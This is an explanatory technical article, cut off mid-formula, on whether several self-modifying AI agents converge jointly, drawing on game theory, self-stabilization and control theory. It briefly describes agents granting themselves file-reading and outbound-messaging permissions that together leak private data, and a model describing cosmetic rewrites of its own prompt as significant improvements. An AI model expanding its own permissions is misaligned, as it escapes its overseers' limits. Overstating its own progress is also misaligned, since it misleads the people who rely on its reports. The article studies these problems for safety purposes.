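# Several self-modifying agents at once: does the whole converge if each agent does?

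## What it means for one agent, and for several, to converge

A self-modifying agent can change its own policy, code or update rule through its actions or learning process. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes, and the update rule is the procedure that turns experience into a new policy. An ordinary learner, such as a program that plays a game many times and shifts towards the moves that worked, changes only its policy. A language-model agent that edits its own harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model, may also rewrite the instructions by which it will make its next change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that revise the mechanism governing their later updates and then reuse it.

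Most of the theory concerns a single agent. A typical theorem guarantees that the agent will settle on a good policy, or that no change it accepts will make it worse, provided that its surroundings follow fixed rules. When several such agents share an environment, each agent's surroundings include the others and change whenever another agent learns. Whether the whole converges if each agent does therefore depends on what "converges" means and on what each agent's guarantee assumes about the others.

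### Four senses of convergence

Write x(t) for the state after t updates. For one agent this is its policy, code and parameters; for several it is the joint state, the states of all agents taken together. Write F(x) for the score that somebody is tracking. At least four different properties go by the name of convergence:

- State convergence: x(t) stops changing after some step, or approaches a limit.
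- Score convergence: F(x(t)) approaches a limit, while x(t) may go on moving among states with equal scores.
- Average convergence: the average of the states, or of the scores, over the first T steps approaches a limit as T grows.
- Monotone improvement: F(x(t)) never falls from one step to the next.

If the score is a continuous function of the state, then convergence of the state implies convergence of the score, which implies convergence of the average score. The reverse implications fail. For example, the scores 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on do not converge, but their average converges to 1/2. Under monotone improvement, the score converges if it is bounded above, but the state can still keep changing among states with equal scores. If there are finitely many states and every change strictly raises the score, the state converges too, because the agent can never return to a state it has left and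 eventually runs out of changes. None of the four properties guarantees that the agent ends up in a good state.

Researchers on learning in games had to distinguish early on between the convergence of strategies, of payoffs and of average payoffs. Singh, Kearns and Mansour studied players who adjust their strategies in small steps in whichever direction raises their payoff. They proved that, in a restricted class of repeated games, the average payoff over time converges, but showed that the strategies and the payoffs themselves need not. Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate*, then proved that strategies and payoffs do converge with a modified step size, and called this the stronger notion. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, complain that most of the field looks at the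 play agents settle on and neglects the payoffs they obtain.

Work on language models also uses "convergence" more loosely. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models released in 2024 and 2025 the tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the text a model reads before each conversation. In each run, a single agent began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted the draft or declared convergence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared convergence in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine. Models stopped in 15 of the 18 runs where they were given no goal, but in only 7 of the 18 where they were told to improve themselves.

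"Convergence" here means that the model reported it had finished. The same model wrote the tests and judged the answers, so its report doesn't prove improvement. Some runs never stopped, including one GPT-4o run that Stroganov let continue to 101 versions. Its prompt length stabilised at 200 to 300 words, which would look like convergence to someone tracking only word count. But in GPT-4o's runs of this kind, about 30% of the distinct words in a typical new version were new. Version 50 kept version 49's eight-section structure but changed its adjectives and section labels, and GPT-4o justified the change as a significant improvement.

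### Guarantees that depend on the other agents

A guarantee about one agent is conditional if it holds only while the other agents stay fixed, and unconditional if it holds whatever they do.

Q-learning is the standard example of a method that is guaranteed to converge under certain conditions. It keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each situation and corrects the estimate after every trial. If the agent tries everything infinitely often, with suitably shrinking corrections, the estimates converge to the true values, which give an optimal policy. The proof assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same probability of leading to each outcome. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that when other agents are present, the value of an action is an average over what the others do,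 and the best policy depends on their policies. If the others act on fixed policies, even random ones, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem and the guarantee still holds. If they are learning as well, the values change while the agent is estimating them, and the guarantee no longer applies. Q-learners may still converge together in some cases. Shoham and colleagues mention, without proof, a conjecture that they reach an equilibrium when all of them receive the same payoff and explore less and less.

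An agent's regret for an action is the total payoff it would have received by playing that action in every round, against the moves the others actually made, minus the total it did receive. A no-regret learning method guarantees that, against any opponent, the largest of these regrets divided by the number of rounds does not stay above zero in the long run. This does not guarantee that any agent's policy settles or that the outcome is good for the group. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, as Shoham and colleagues point out, no-regret learning requires constant defection and rules out cooperation that would give both players higher payoffs.

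If each of finitely many agents reaches state convergence whatever the others do, the joint state converges too. Suppose each of n agents stops changing after finitely many steps. Agent i stops at some step T(i), which may depend on how the others behave. After the largest of these n numbers, no agent changes, so the joint state has stopped. The same is true of limits. If each agent's parameters approach a limit, so does the finite list of all their parameters. The argument needs no shared goal, communication or particular order of updates. It can fail with infinitely many agents, because if agent k stops at step k for every k, each agent stops but the joint state never does.

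Conditional guarantees do not combine in this way. Suppose each of two agents is guaranteed to settle once the other has settled. Both guarantees hold if both agents stop, but they also hold if both agents keep changing forever, because neither condition is ever met. The guarantees alone therefore don't establish whether the pair will settle. This is a problem because conditional testing is the usual kind. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a paper of impossibility results about procedures that accept or reject a system's proposed changes to itself, describes replacing one component while holding the others fixed as the most common case in practice.

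An agent's best response to the others is a strategy that gives it the highest payoff available while their strategies stay the same. In symbols, s\* is a best response for agent i if u(s\*, r) ≥ u(s, r) for every strategy s it could use, where u is its payoff and r is the other agents' strategies. Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, asked for two properties in an agent that meets other learners, convergence and rationality. As Shoham and colleagues restate them, convergence requires the agent to always converge to a stationary policy, one that no longer changes, and rationality requires it to converge to a best response if its opponent converges to a stationary policy.

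Suppose each of two agents has both properties. Because convergence is unconditional, both settle. Each then faces a settled opponent, so each ends at a best response to the other. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a joint state in which no agent can raise its own payoff by changing alone.

Bowling and Veloso found that existing algorithms failed to meet both criteria at once. They proved that their own algorithm was rational, and supported its convergence with experiments on a number of games. Shoham and colleagues object that the criteria can be too weak, since rationality requires a best response only if the opponents settle, and many never do. They also object that the criteria can be too strong, since an agent can't achieve an exact best response without some limit on what the opponent may do.

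A Nash equilibrium is also not obviously the right goal. Shoham and colleagues give a game in which one player picks Up or Down and the other picks Left or Right. Down gives the first player a higher payoff whatever the second does. If the first player keeps playing Down, the second learns to play Left, and their payoffs are 2 and 1. If the first player keeps playing Up instead, the second learns to play Right, and their payoffs are 3 and 2. The first player does better by forgoing its best response because the second learns from the first player's behaviour.

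Unconditional convergence can be built into every agent, but this doesn't ensure a good result. Suppose an agent can move its one parameter by at most 1/2 in the first update, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The parameter can never travel further than 1 in total, so it has a limit whatever the other agents do. If it starts at 0 and the best value is 10, its limit is at most 1. Any finite number of such agents converge jointly, but possibly to a state hardly better than the one they began in. An acceptance gate, the rule by which an agent decides whether to adopt a proposed change, also guarantees convergence without improvement if it rejects every proposal. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink to zero too, but their sum grows without bound, so the agent can reach any value. It can then also swing back and forth between distant values forever, more and more slowly, so convergence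 again requires an argument.

### Two agents with one payoff

A conditional guarantee can fail even in a very small example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive the same payoff: 1 if both choose 0, 2 if exactly one chooses 1, and 0 if both choose 1. The example comes from *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026), which states it as a loss to minimise (the payoff here is 3 minus that loss) and compares it to two robots that take the same shortcut and collide.

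Suppose each agent follows a simple rule of self-improvement, changing its choice whenever that would raise the payoff, given the other agent's current choice. While the other agent stays fixed, this rule has every desirable property listed above. The agent changes at most once and then stays at its best response, and the payoff never falls. Here is what happens when both agents start at 0 and follow the rule, first with simultaneous updates, in which both change at once in response to each other's previous choice, and then with sequential updates, in which they take turns and each responds to the other's latest choice.

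| Step | Simultaneous: joint state | Payoff | Sequential: joint state | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | 1 | (0,0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1,1) | 0 | (1,0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0,0) | 1 | (1,0) | 2 |
| 3 | (1,1) | 0 | (1,0) | 2 |

At (0,0) each agent correctly computes that switching to 1 alone would raise the payoff from 1 to 2. Both switch, and the payoff drops to 0. At (1,1) each correctly computes that switching back alone would raise the payoff to 2, so both return to 0 and the cycle repeats. The cause is interference, where one agent's change reduces or reverses the value of another's. The second agent's switch from 0 to 1 is worth +1 if the first agent stays at 0, but −2 if the first has already switched.

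In the simultaneous run, only the averages converge, and that is of little use. The average payoff tends to 1/2, less than the 1 that the agents would have earned by never changing. Each agent's average choice also tends to 1/2, but this is misleading because it doesn't show that the agents' choices always coincide. Two agents who tossed independent fair coins would have the same average choices but an average payoff of (1 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 5/4. Each agent in the cycle also has high regret. Always choosing 0 against the same opponent choices would have earned 1 and 2 in turn, an average of 3/2, which is 1 more per round than the agent earned. A no-regret learner could not stay in this cycle forever, because its guarantee is unconditional.

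With sequential updates, the first agent moves to 1, the second stays at 0 because switching would lower its payoff by 2, and both stop at the maximum payoff of 2. Sequential updates must stop because each change raises the payoff that both agents receive, and there are only four joint states. The common payoff acts as a potential function, a function of the joint state that rises whenever one agent improves its own payoff. Both (1,0) and (0,1) are Nash equilibria. Simultaneous updates would also stay at either one if they started there, but they never reach either from (0,0), so the existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee that the agents will reach it.

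The agents can also converge without taking strict turns. Suppose that each agent, whenever it sees a profitable change, tosses a coin and makes the change only on heads. In each round, the probability that exactly one agent moves is 1/2, so the pair reaches an equilibrium after two rounds on average. State convergence therefore holds with probability 1, but monotone improvement is not guaranteed, because both agents may still move at once and lower the payoff.

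Agents that take turns can still get stuck at a poor outcome. If the payoffs are instead 1 at (0,0), 0 at (1,0) and (0,1), and 2 at (1,1), neither agent can gain by changing alone from (0,0), so both stay there under either order of updates. The joint state has converged in all four senses, but at a Nash equilibrium with half the best available payoff. Ilin and Richtárik call this a single-block trap, and their convergence theorem has to exclude such traps by assumption. On a finite problem, their condition for progress to the optimum can hold only if every state that no single agent can improve is already optimal. Their example of a trap is a pair of software modules whose shared interface can be changed only by editing both at once.

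### Combining changes that are safe one by one

The same difficulty arises with safety. In their October 2026 survey, Pu and colleagues list an open problem of recursive self-improvement: under what conditions do requirements that individual updates satisfy still hold after those updates are combined and the updating mechanism itself is revised? They call for counterexamples in which changes that are "safe in isolation" conflict through shared memory, permissions or evaluation state, hoping these will reveal the missing assumptions. They pose the problem for updates to a system and don't specifically discuss several agents, but nothing in it requires all the updates to belong to one agent.

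A counterexample of this sort is easy to write down. Suppose the requirement is that no private file leaves a machine. One agent gives itself permission to read private files and pass on their contents, which is harmless as long as no agent can send anything out. Another gives itself permission to send messages out, which is harmless as long as no agent can hand it private contents. Each update passes a check against the old joint state, but together they break the requirement. If the second agent's update were checked against the joint state left by the first, it would fail and would not go through. The hard part is finding a sufficient condition that still holds when the agents may also change the checks.

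## Programs and control loops assembled from parts that settle

Researchers have had sufficient conditions for decades for a whole system to settle when each part settles on its own and can change its variables but not its rules. Some come from computer science, where the parts are programs that recover from errors, and others from control engineering, where the parts are machines that respond to each other's signals. In both fields, the conditions concern whether a part's output returns to it as input and, if so, how much the output has grown or shrunk by then.

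### Self-stabilizing programs

A program is self-stabilizing if, from any starting state, it reaches a set of correct states and stays there. Edsger Dijkstra introduced the idea in 1974. Gouda (2002), in *Multiphase Stabilization*, calls the two parts of this definition convergence (every run reaches the set) and closure (no action leads out of it). Because it can start from any state, such a program recovers by itself from any error that scrambles its variables. *Ideal Stabilization* (2009) points out that its behaviour is unpredictable until it has recovered.

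The program may keep changing state within the correct set. For example, the processes in a token ring are arranged in a circle and pass along a token that gives its holder permission to act. The correct states are those with exactly one token, and the token never stops moving. So the joint state doesn't converge, but a score that is 1 in correct states and 0 in all others does converge.

### Layers that settle in order

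Gouda and Herman (1991), in *Adaptive programming*, gave several ways to combine programs so that the result keeps the adaptive properties of its parts. One of them stacks the parts in layers. As Beauquier, Gradinariu and Johnen, in *Cross-over Composition*, describe it, each layer depends on variables that the layers below it bring to rest. Three conditions are enough for the whole stack to settle:

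1. Each layer writes only its own variables, and reads only those and the variables of lower layers.
2. Once all lower layers have settled, the layer itself settles, whatever values its own variables have by then.
3. No layer that is able to act waits forever for its turn.

The proof is by induction on the layers. Layer 1 reads nothing that another layer writes, so it behaves as it would alone and settles at some time T(1). If layers 1 to j−1 have all settled by time T(j−1), the inputs of layer j are constant from then on. By the second condition, layer j then settles at some later time T(j), and the higher layers can't disturb it because they write nothing that it reads. Applying this argument to each layer in turn shows that the whole stack of k layers settles. If layer j needs at most d(j) steps once its inputs are constant, the stack needs at most d(1) + d(2) + … + d(k) steps.

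Each layer above the first is guaranteed to settle only if the layer below it settles. Guarantees like this did not combine for two agents waiting for each other, but they do here because the first layer settles without depending on any other, which lets the second settle, and so on up through the layers.

The second condition has to cover every starting state because the upper layers run while the lower ones are still settling. Suppose layer 1 elects a leader among networked computers, layer 2 builds a tree of connections with the leader at its root, and layer 3 counts the computers by adding up along the tree. While the election is still wrong, layer 2 builds a tree with the wrong root and layer 3 produces a meaningless count. Both layers must recover from these mistakes once the election is right, and a counting program that works only if it starts at zero could stay wrong forever.

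The lower layers don't have to stop if they eventually satisfy what the upper layers assume. *A Uniform Self-Stabilizing Minimum Diameter Spanning Tree Algorithm* (2013) restates a theorem of this form, in which one protocol stabilizes to a property and a second stabilizes if that property holds. Beauquier and colleagues describe a leader-election program made of three such parts. One ensures that processes get turns at a bounded ratio, another keeps a token circulating as long as that bound holds, and the last elects a leader as long as a token circulates.

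Designers can also enforce the order instead of relying on it. *Self-Stabilizing Construction of a Minimal Weakly ST-Reachable Directed Acyclic Graph* (2020) uses a variant in which the upper layer cannot act until the lower layer has no actions left to take. This avoids work on inputs that are about to change, but it requires a lower layer that eventually stops acting. *Engineering Resilient Collective Adaptive Systems by Self-Stabilisation* (2017) builds the order into a restricted programming language. The proof is by induction on the structure of a program. An expression settles once the expressions inside it have settled, so every complete program in the language is self-stabilizing if the built-in operations are.

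All of this depends on the first condition, which fixes what each agent reads. An agent that can edit its own code could break that condition with a single edit that makes it read something a higher layer writes.

### Where the induction breaks

The induction needs a first layer that reads nothing from the others. If two parts each read what the other writes, neither can be that layer. *Fast and compact self-stabilizing verification, computation, and fault detection of an MST* (2015) warns that a combination of self-stabilizing algorithms may not be self-stabilizing, and checks component by component that its parts still stabilize together.

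Gouda gives a small example of the failure. Processes numbered 0 to r−1 stand in a ring, and each holds a 0 or a 1. Every process except process 0 copies its left neighbour's value if the two values differ. Process 0 flips its value if it equals the value of process r−1. If the others stay fixed, each process makes at most one move and then stops. Together they are supposed to behave as a token ring, in which exactly one process can move at any time.

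With four processes, the ring can fail as follows. Start with the values 0100, listed from process 0 to process 3, and let one process move at a time:

- Process 2 copies process 1, giving 0110.
- Process 1 copies process 0, giving 0010.
- Process 0 flips, giving 1010.
- Process 3 copies process 2, giving 1011.

The last state is the first with every value flipped, so repeating the same four moves leads back to 0100. In every state along the way, three processes can move, when only one should be able to. No process acts on old information, and all processes move equally often, but the ring never reaches a correct state.

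As a remedy, Gouda proposes pausing process 0 periodically, whether or not an error has occurred. During the pause, the ring becomes a chain of layers in which process 1 copies process 0, process 2 copies process 1, and so on until all the values are equal. That is a correct state, and when process 0 resumes, a single token circulates. This adds some delay while process 0 waits.

The same argument proves that from any state of the ring at least one run leads to a correct state. Ebnenasir and Farahat (2010), in *Towards an Extensible Framework for Automated Design of Self-Stabilization*, call this weak convergence, and call it strong convergence when every run reaches a correct state. Weak convergence is enough to ensure that a run reaches a correct state if the run meets a demanding fairness condition, that any move available in a state that keeps recurring is eventually made from that state.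 The failing run violates this condition because it returns to 0100 forever but process 1 never moves from there, although that move would give 0000, which is a correct state.

Such cycles are easy to miss. Ebnenasir and Farahat wrote a tool that adds recovery moves to a program while trying to avoid cycles outside the correct set. With its help they found such a cycle in a published program that was designed by hand and claimed to be correct. The program is meant to pair up neighbouring processes on a ring. In this problem each process can detect locally that something is wrong, but whether its correction helps depends on what its neighbours do, so processes can interfere with each other even though they all serve the same goal.

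### Two numbers that follow each other

When two parts influence each other, whether they settle can depend on how strong the influence is. Suppose one part holds a number x and resets it to a·y, while the other holds y and resets it to b·x, where a and b are constants. If either number stays fixed, the other settles in one step. Unless ab = 1, both numbers can stay unchanged only at x = y = 0.

If both parts update simultaneously, every two steps multiply x and y by ab, since x becomes a·(b·x) and y becomes b·(a·y). Both numbers therefore approach 0 from every starting point exactly when |ab| < 1. If the parts take turns, with x first, y becomes b·(a·y) = ab·y in a single round, so the condition is the same and only the speed differs.

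The table shows the pair (x, y), starting from (1, 1), for three choices of a and b. In each step both parts update once, either simultaneously or in turn.

| Step | a=2, b=0.4: simultaneous | a=2, b=0.4: in turn | a=b=1.2: simultaneous | a=b=1.2: in turn | a=1, b=−1: simultaneous | a=1, b=−1: in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 0.4) | (2, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.2) | (1.2, 1.44) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
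| 2 | (0.8, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.64) | (1.44, 1.44) | (1.73, 2.07) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| 3 | (1.6, 0.32) | (1.28, 0.51) | (1.73, 1.73) | (2.49, 2.99) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 4 | (0.64, 0.64) | (1.02, 0.41) | (2.07, 2.07) | (3.58, 4.30) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

With a = 2 and b = 0.4, the product is 0.8 and the pair settles, even though x doubles in the first step. The pair can settle when one part overreacts if the other underreacts enough to compensate. With a = b = 1.2, the product is 1.44 and both numbers grow without limit. With a = 1 and b = −1, the simultaneous run repeats every four steps.

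Taking turns was enough for the two agents who each chose 0 or 1 and shared a payoff, but it fixes neither of the last two cases, which fail for different reasons. With a = 1 and b = −1, one part sets its number equal to the other's, and the other sets its number to the negative of the first's. When they take turns, they pass through the same four states as when they update simultaneously. Only one number changes at a time, and each change moves that number exactly to its target. No potential function can exist, because it would have to rise with each of the four changes and still return to its starting value.

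With a = b = 1.2, there is a potential function. Suppose each part's payoff is minus half the squared distance to its target. Then whenever one part moves, the function 1.2xy − (x² + y²)/2 changes by exactly as much as that part's payoff. But the function has no maximum, because when x = y = t it equals 0.2t², which grows without bound. So when there are infinitely many states, unlike in the 0/1 example, a potential function doesn't guarantee that agents who take turns will eventually stop changing.

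### The small-gain theorem

In control engineering, a part's gain is the factor by which it can enlarge a signal. In the example the gains are |a| and |b|, and the condition |ab| < 1 is the simplest case of the small-gain theorem. *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (Zames, 1966) proves a general version without assuming that the parts respond in proportion to their inputs or behave the same way over time. If the product of the gains around the loop is below 1, bounded disturbances from outside produce only bounded responses.

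The nonlinear version rests on a guarantee called input-to-state stability, which Eduardo Sontag introduced. For a part with state x and input y, it requires that at every time t

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |y| so far).

The term β is the effect of the starting state and fades to zero with time. The function γ is the gain; it is zero at zero and increases with the size of the input. The bound holds unconditionally. It implies that x goes to zero if y does, but otherwise only limits how far y can drive x from zero.

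Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, proved that two such guarantees combine under a condition on their gains, γ₁ and γ₂. The condition uses slightly enlarged gains, γ₁(s) + ρ₁(γ₁(s)) and γ₂(s) + ρ₂(γ₂(s)), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are zero at zero and increase without bound. If, for some choice of ρ₁ and ρ₂, applying the enlarged gains one after the other to any s gives at most s, the pair as a whole is input-to-state stable. If the condition holds only for s above some threshold, the theorem still guarantees that the pair ends up within a bounded distance of zero.

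With proportional gains g₁ and g₂, the condition is g₁g₂ < 1. For the core of the proof, let X and Y be the largest values that |x| and |y| keep returning close to in the long run. Because the effects of the starting states fade, X ≤ g₁Y and Y ≤ g₂X, so X ≤ g₁g₂X. If X is finite and g₁g₂ < 1, then X = 0 and therefore Y = 0.

The proof needs X to be finite, but X can be infinite. In *An ISS Small Gain Theorem for General Networks*, Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2007) construct two identical systems, each of which returns to zero in the long run under any bounded input. Their long-run gains are therefore zero, and the small-gain condition holds trivially. But when each receives the other's state as its input, both can grow to infinity in finite time. Each system's guarantee assumes a bounded input, and the other system's state may not be bounded. Input-to-state stability rules this out because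 it limits the state at every moment, not only in the long run.

The slight enlargement of the gains is also necessary, because a loop that shrinks large signals by almost nothing has no useful resistance to disturbance, even if it shrinks every signal. Dashkovskiy and colleagues give an example in which each part responds to an input of size s with at most s(1 − e^(−s)). This bound is always below s, but the difference vanishes as s grows. A constant outside push of about 0.00045 is then enough to hold both parts at 10, and even weaker pushes can hold them at higher values.

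A stack of layers always passes the test because the upper layer has no influence on the lower one. One of the two gains is therefore zero, and so is their product, however strongly the upper layer reacts. Jiang and colleagues derive this one-way case from their theorem, and Dashkovskiy and colleagues extend it to chains of any length. Layering and weak mutual influence are two ways of meeting the same condition, at least for parts that have gains in this sense.

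Because only the product of the gains matters, a low gain in one part can offset a high gain in the other. Jiang and colleagues show that for a certain class of controlled systems, a designer can choose the feedback to give the system practically any desired gain. Someone who controls only one of the two parts may therefore be able to stabilise the pair, if the other part's gain is known.

### More than two parts

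Three or more parts can fail to settle together even if every pair settles. Suppose three parts each reset their number to 0.6 times the sum of the other two. Any two of them, with the third held at zero, have a loop product of 0.36 and settle quickly. But if all three start at 1, they grow to 1.2, then 1.44, and so on without limit. With n such parts and a factor g, the group settles only if g(n − 1) < 1, so larger groups need weaker coupling.

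Dashkovskiy and colleagues give the general condition using a matrix of gains, in which the entry in row i and column j is the influence of part j on part i. For proportional gains, the whole is input-to-state stable if the spectral radius of this matrix is below 1. The spectral radius is the long-run factor by which signals grow with each pass through the matrix, so the condition means that every influence eventually dies out. In the example, the spectral radius is 1.2, so the condition is not met. The theorem also holds for parts that update in discrete steps, as learning agents do. *A Lyapunov based nonlinear small-gain theorem for discontinuous discrete-time large-scale systems* (Grüne and Sigurani, 2014) proves a version that allows abrupt jumps, which matters for any part that switches between options instead of adjusting gradually.

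If each part responds only to the strongest of its inputs, rather than to their sum, the whole settles if the product of the gains around every closed loop is below 1. For example, if three parts each hold a number and reset it to 0.6 times the larger of the other two, the largest number falls to 0.6 times its previous value at each step.

A system that fails the small-gain test may still be stable. Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007) note that the stability of many loops cannot be determined with the theorem, which uses only the sizes of the responses, not their direction or timing. The matching pair with a = 1 and b = −1, for example, settles if each part moves only halfway to its target at each step. From (1, 1) the pair goes to (1, 0), then (0.5, −0.5), then (0, −0.5), and spirals in to zero. With a = b = 1.2, both numbers grow by 10% per step even with half steps, but changing b to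 −1.2 makes the pair settle. If nothing is known about the other part except the size of its response, the test can't be loosened much. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves that a modified version of the test is both necessary and sufficient for a loop to remain stable under a whole class of disturbances to its parts.

### Acting on old information

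So far every part has used the current state of the others, or their state one step earlier. In practice, information may arrive late and parts may update at different speeds, which can keep a pair from settling when it otherwise would. Let a = b = 1, so that each part copies the other, and start them at 0 and 1. If they take turns, they have the same value after one copy. If each reads a value recorded before the other's latest change, they can swap 0 and 1 forever.

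Chazan and Miranker (1969), in *Chaotic relaxation*, studied such updates for systems of linear equations. They found that the parts converge under every permitted pattern of order and delay exactly when the matrix of the absolute values of the update rule's coefficients has a spectral radius below 1. For the pair x ← a·y and y ← b·x, this condition is again |ab| < 1.

Whether or not the updates are linear, the parts converge if the joint update is a contraction in the maximum norm. This means that there is a solution x\* and a number c < 1 such that, if every part is within distance D of its value in x\*, every updated value is within cD. *Convergence of Asynchronous Matrix Iterations Subject to Diagonal Dominance* traces the result to Chazan and Miranker and cites the 1989 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis, *Parallel and Distributed Computation*, for the proof. Every part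 must also keep updating forever, and every old value must eventually drop out of use. Delays may be irregular and have no fixed upper limit.

The proof resembles the one for layers, with stages of time in place of layers. At first all values, including the outdated ones still in use, lie within D of the solution. Any update computed from them lies within cD of the solution, however old the values it uses. Once every part has updated and the earlier values are no longer used, all values in use lie within cD. Repeating the argument gives bounds of c²D, c³D and so on. The argument works because the condition limits each part separately, so a mixture of old and new values works as well as a set recorded at one moment.

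Each part may have its own unit of distance. With a = 2 and b = 0.4, the update is not a contraction if x and y share a unit, because the new x can be twice the previous y. If x is instead measured in units of √5 (about 2.24) and y in units of 1, each new value is at most 0.894 times the previous value of the other. The pair therefore settles under any delays that meet the two requirements.

A pair that settles only because of the signs of its coefficients has no such protection. For example, with a = 1.2, b = −1.2 and half steps, the distance from zero shrinks by about 22% per step when both parts use current values. Replacing the coefficients with their absolute values gives a spectral radius of 1.1, so Chazan and Miranker's condition fails. Suppose each part now reads the other's value only every few steps and uses the last value it read in between. If the parts read every two steps, the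 pair still settles, but more slowly. If they read every three steps, the pair diverges, and its distance from zero grows by almost 6% between reads. Although neither part has changed its rule, three half steps towards the same outdated target cover seven eighths of the way, which removes most of the damping that made the pair settle.

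## Fictitious play and regret matching in Shapley's game

The parts in the previous section responded to each other's current or recent values, but an agent can also respond to the whole record of what the others have done. Long-run averages move slowly, and in some games two agents who respond to them settle. But in 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a small game in which even the averages keep moving forever. Agents that track their regrets do better in one respect, because each has an unconditional guarantee and these guarantees combine into one about the group.

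### Fictitious play

George W. Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. In each round, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action so far and plays a best response to those frequencies. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that each player acts as if the opponent used the same mixed strategy (a probability for each action) in every round, and estimates that strategy from past play.

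Fictitious play works if the opponent really does choose actions with fixed probabilities. Suppose the opponent chooses actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the player earns 1 for matching the opponent's choice and 0 otherwise. The observed frequencies approach these probabilities, so from some round on, action 1 has always been the opponent's most frequent choice so far, and the player always chooses it. If two actions were equally good, the player might switch between them forever, but its average payoff would still converge to the best available.

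When both players use fictitious play, each player's assumption about the other is wrong, and this guarantee no longer applies. But Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average payoffs still converge to the value of the game. The value is the highest average payoff that one player can guarantee, whatever the other does. Convergence can be very slow. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, gave zero-sum games with n actions per player in which, if ties are broken unfavourably, the error after t rounds shrinks only like t^(−1/n). With ten actions per player, halving the error then takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

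Fictitious play also converges in games with a potential function and, as Koichi Miyasawa showed in 1961, in two-player games where each player has two actions. Shapley wrote in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* that some had conjectured it always converges to equilibrium. In his counterexample, each of the two players has three actions.

### Shapley's game

The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

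| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player wins by matching the column player's number. The column player wins by choosing 3 against 1, 1 against 2, or 2 against 3. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Each then wins a third of the rounds, and nobody wins the rest.

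The players compete over who wins, but both want to avoid the three cells where neither gets anything. Shapley thought that fictitious play could fail only in a game with both competition and coordination. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) separates the two by writing his game as a combination of a zero-sum game and a game with identical payoffs. Fictitious play converges in both kinds of game, but not in this combination.

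Suppose both players start with action 1, and that a player whose best responses are tied keeps its current action. In round 1 the row player wins. The best response to row 1 is column 3, so in round 2 the column player switches and wins. The column player has now chosen columns 1 and 3 once each, so the row player is indifferent and stays at row 1 for round 3. After that, column 3 leads by two to one, and the row player switches to row 3 in round 4. After that round, the row player has chosen row 1 three times and row 3 only once, so the column player stays at column 3 until row 3 leads the count. This gives the row player four consecutive wins.

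Play continues in runs, in which both players repeat their choices:

| Run | Choices (row, column) | Length | Rounds so far | Counts of rows 1, 2, 3 | Counts of columns 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 2 | 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 2 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | 4 | 7 | 3, 0, 4 | 1, 0, 6 |
| 4 | (3, 2) | 7 | 14 | 3, 0, 11 | 1, 7, 6 |
| 5 | (2, 2) | 12 | 26 | 3, 12, 11 | 1, 19, 6 |
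| 6 | (2, 1) | 19 | 45 | 3, 31, 11 | 20, 19, 6 |
| 7 | (1, 1) | 29 | 74 | 32, 31, 11 | 49, 19, 6 |
| 8 | (1, 3) | 44 | 118 | 76, 31, 11 | 49, 19, 50 |

A run ends when the count of the winner's current action overtakes that of its previous action, which takes longer the more the winner used the previous action. Working through the counts shows that, from the fifth run on, each run is as long as the one before it plus the one three before it, plus 3. For example, 44 = 29 + 12 + 3. If successive lengths grow by a factor g, then g³ = g² + 1, which gives g ≈ 1.466, the figure Shapley reports. Each run is eventually about 47% longer than the one before, and each pair of choices lasts about ten times as long the next time it occurs.

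This growth keeps the frequencies from settling. If all runs had the same length, each new run would be a smaller share of the record, and the frequencies would converge to 1/3. Here each run makes up about 32% of all rounds played by the time it ends, so it shifts the frequencies substantially however long the record is. Eventually, each action's frequency swings between about 13% and 59%.

The failure doesn't depend on the exact payoffs or on how the players break ties. Shapley proved it for a class of games with the same ranking of outcomes, and noted that small changes to the proof cover players who take turns. In the game above, each of the six switches would raise the switching player's payoff from 0 to 1 if the other player stayed put, and together they lead back to the start. So the game has no potential function to guarantee that players who move one at a time eventually stop switching.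 *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* notes that some starting conditions do lead to the Nash equilibrium, but they are exceptions.

### Regret matching

In symbols, an agent's regret for action k after T rounds is

R(k) = Σ [u(k, r(t)) − u(s(t), r(t))],

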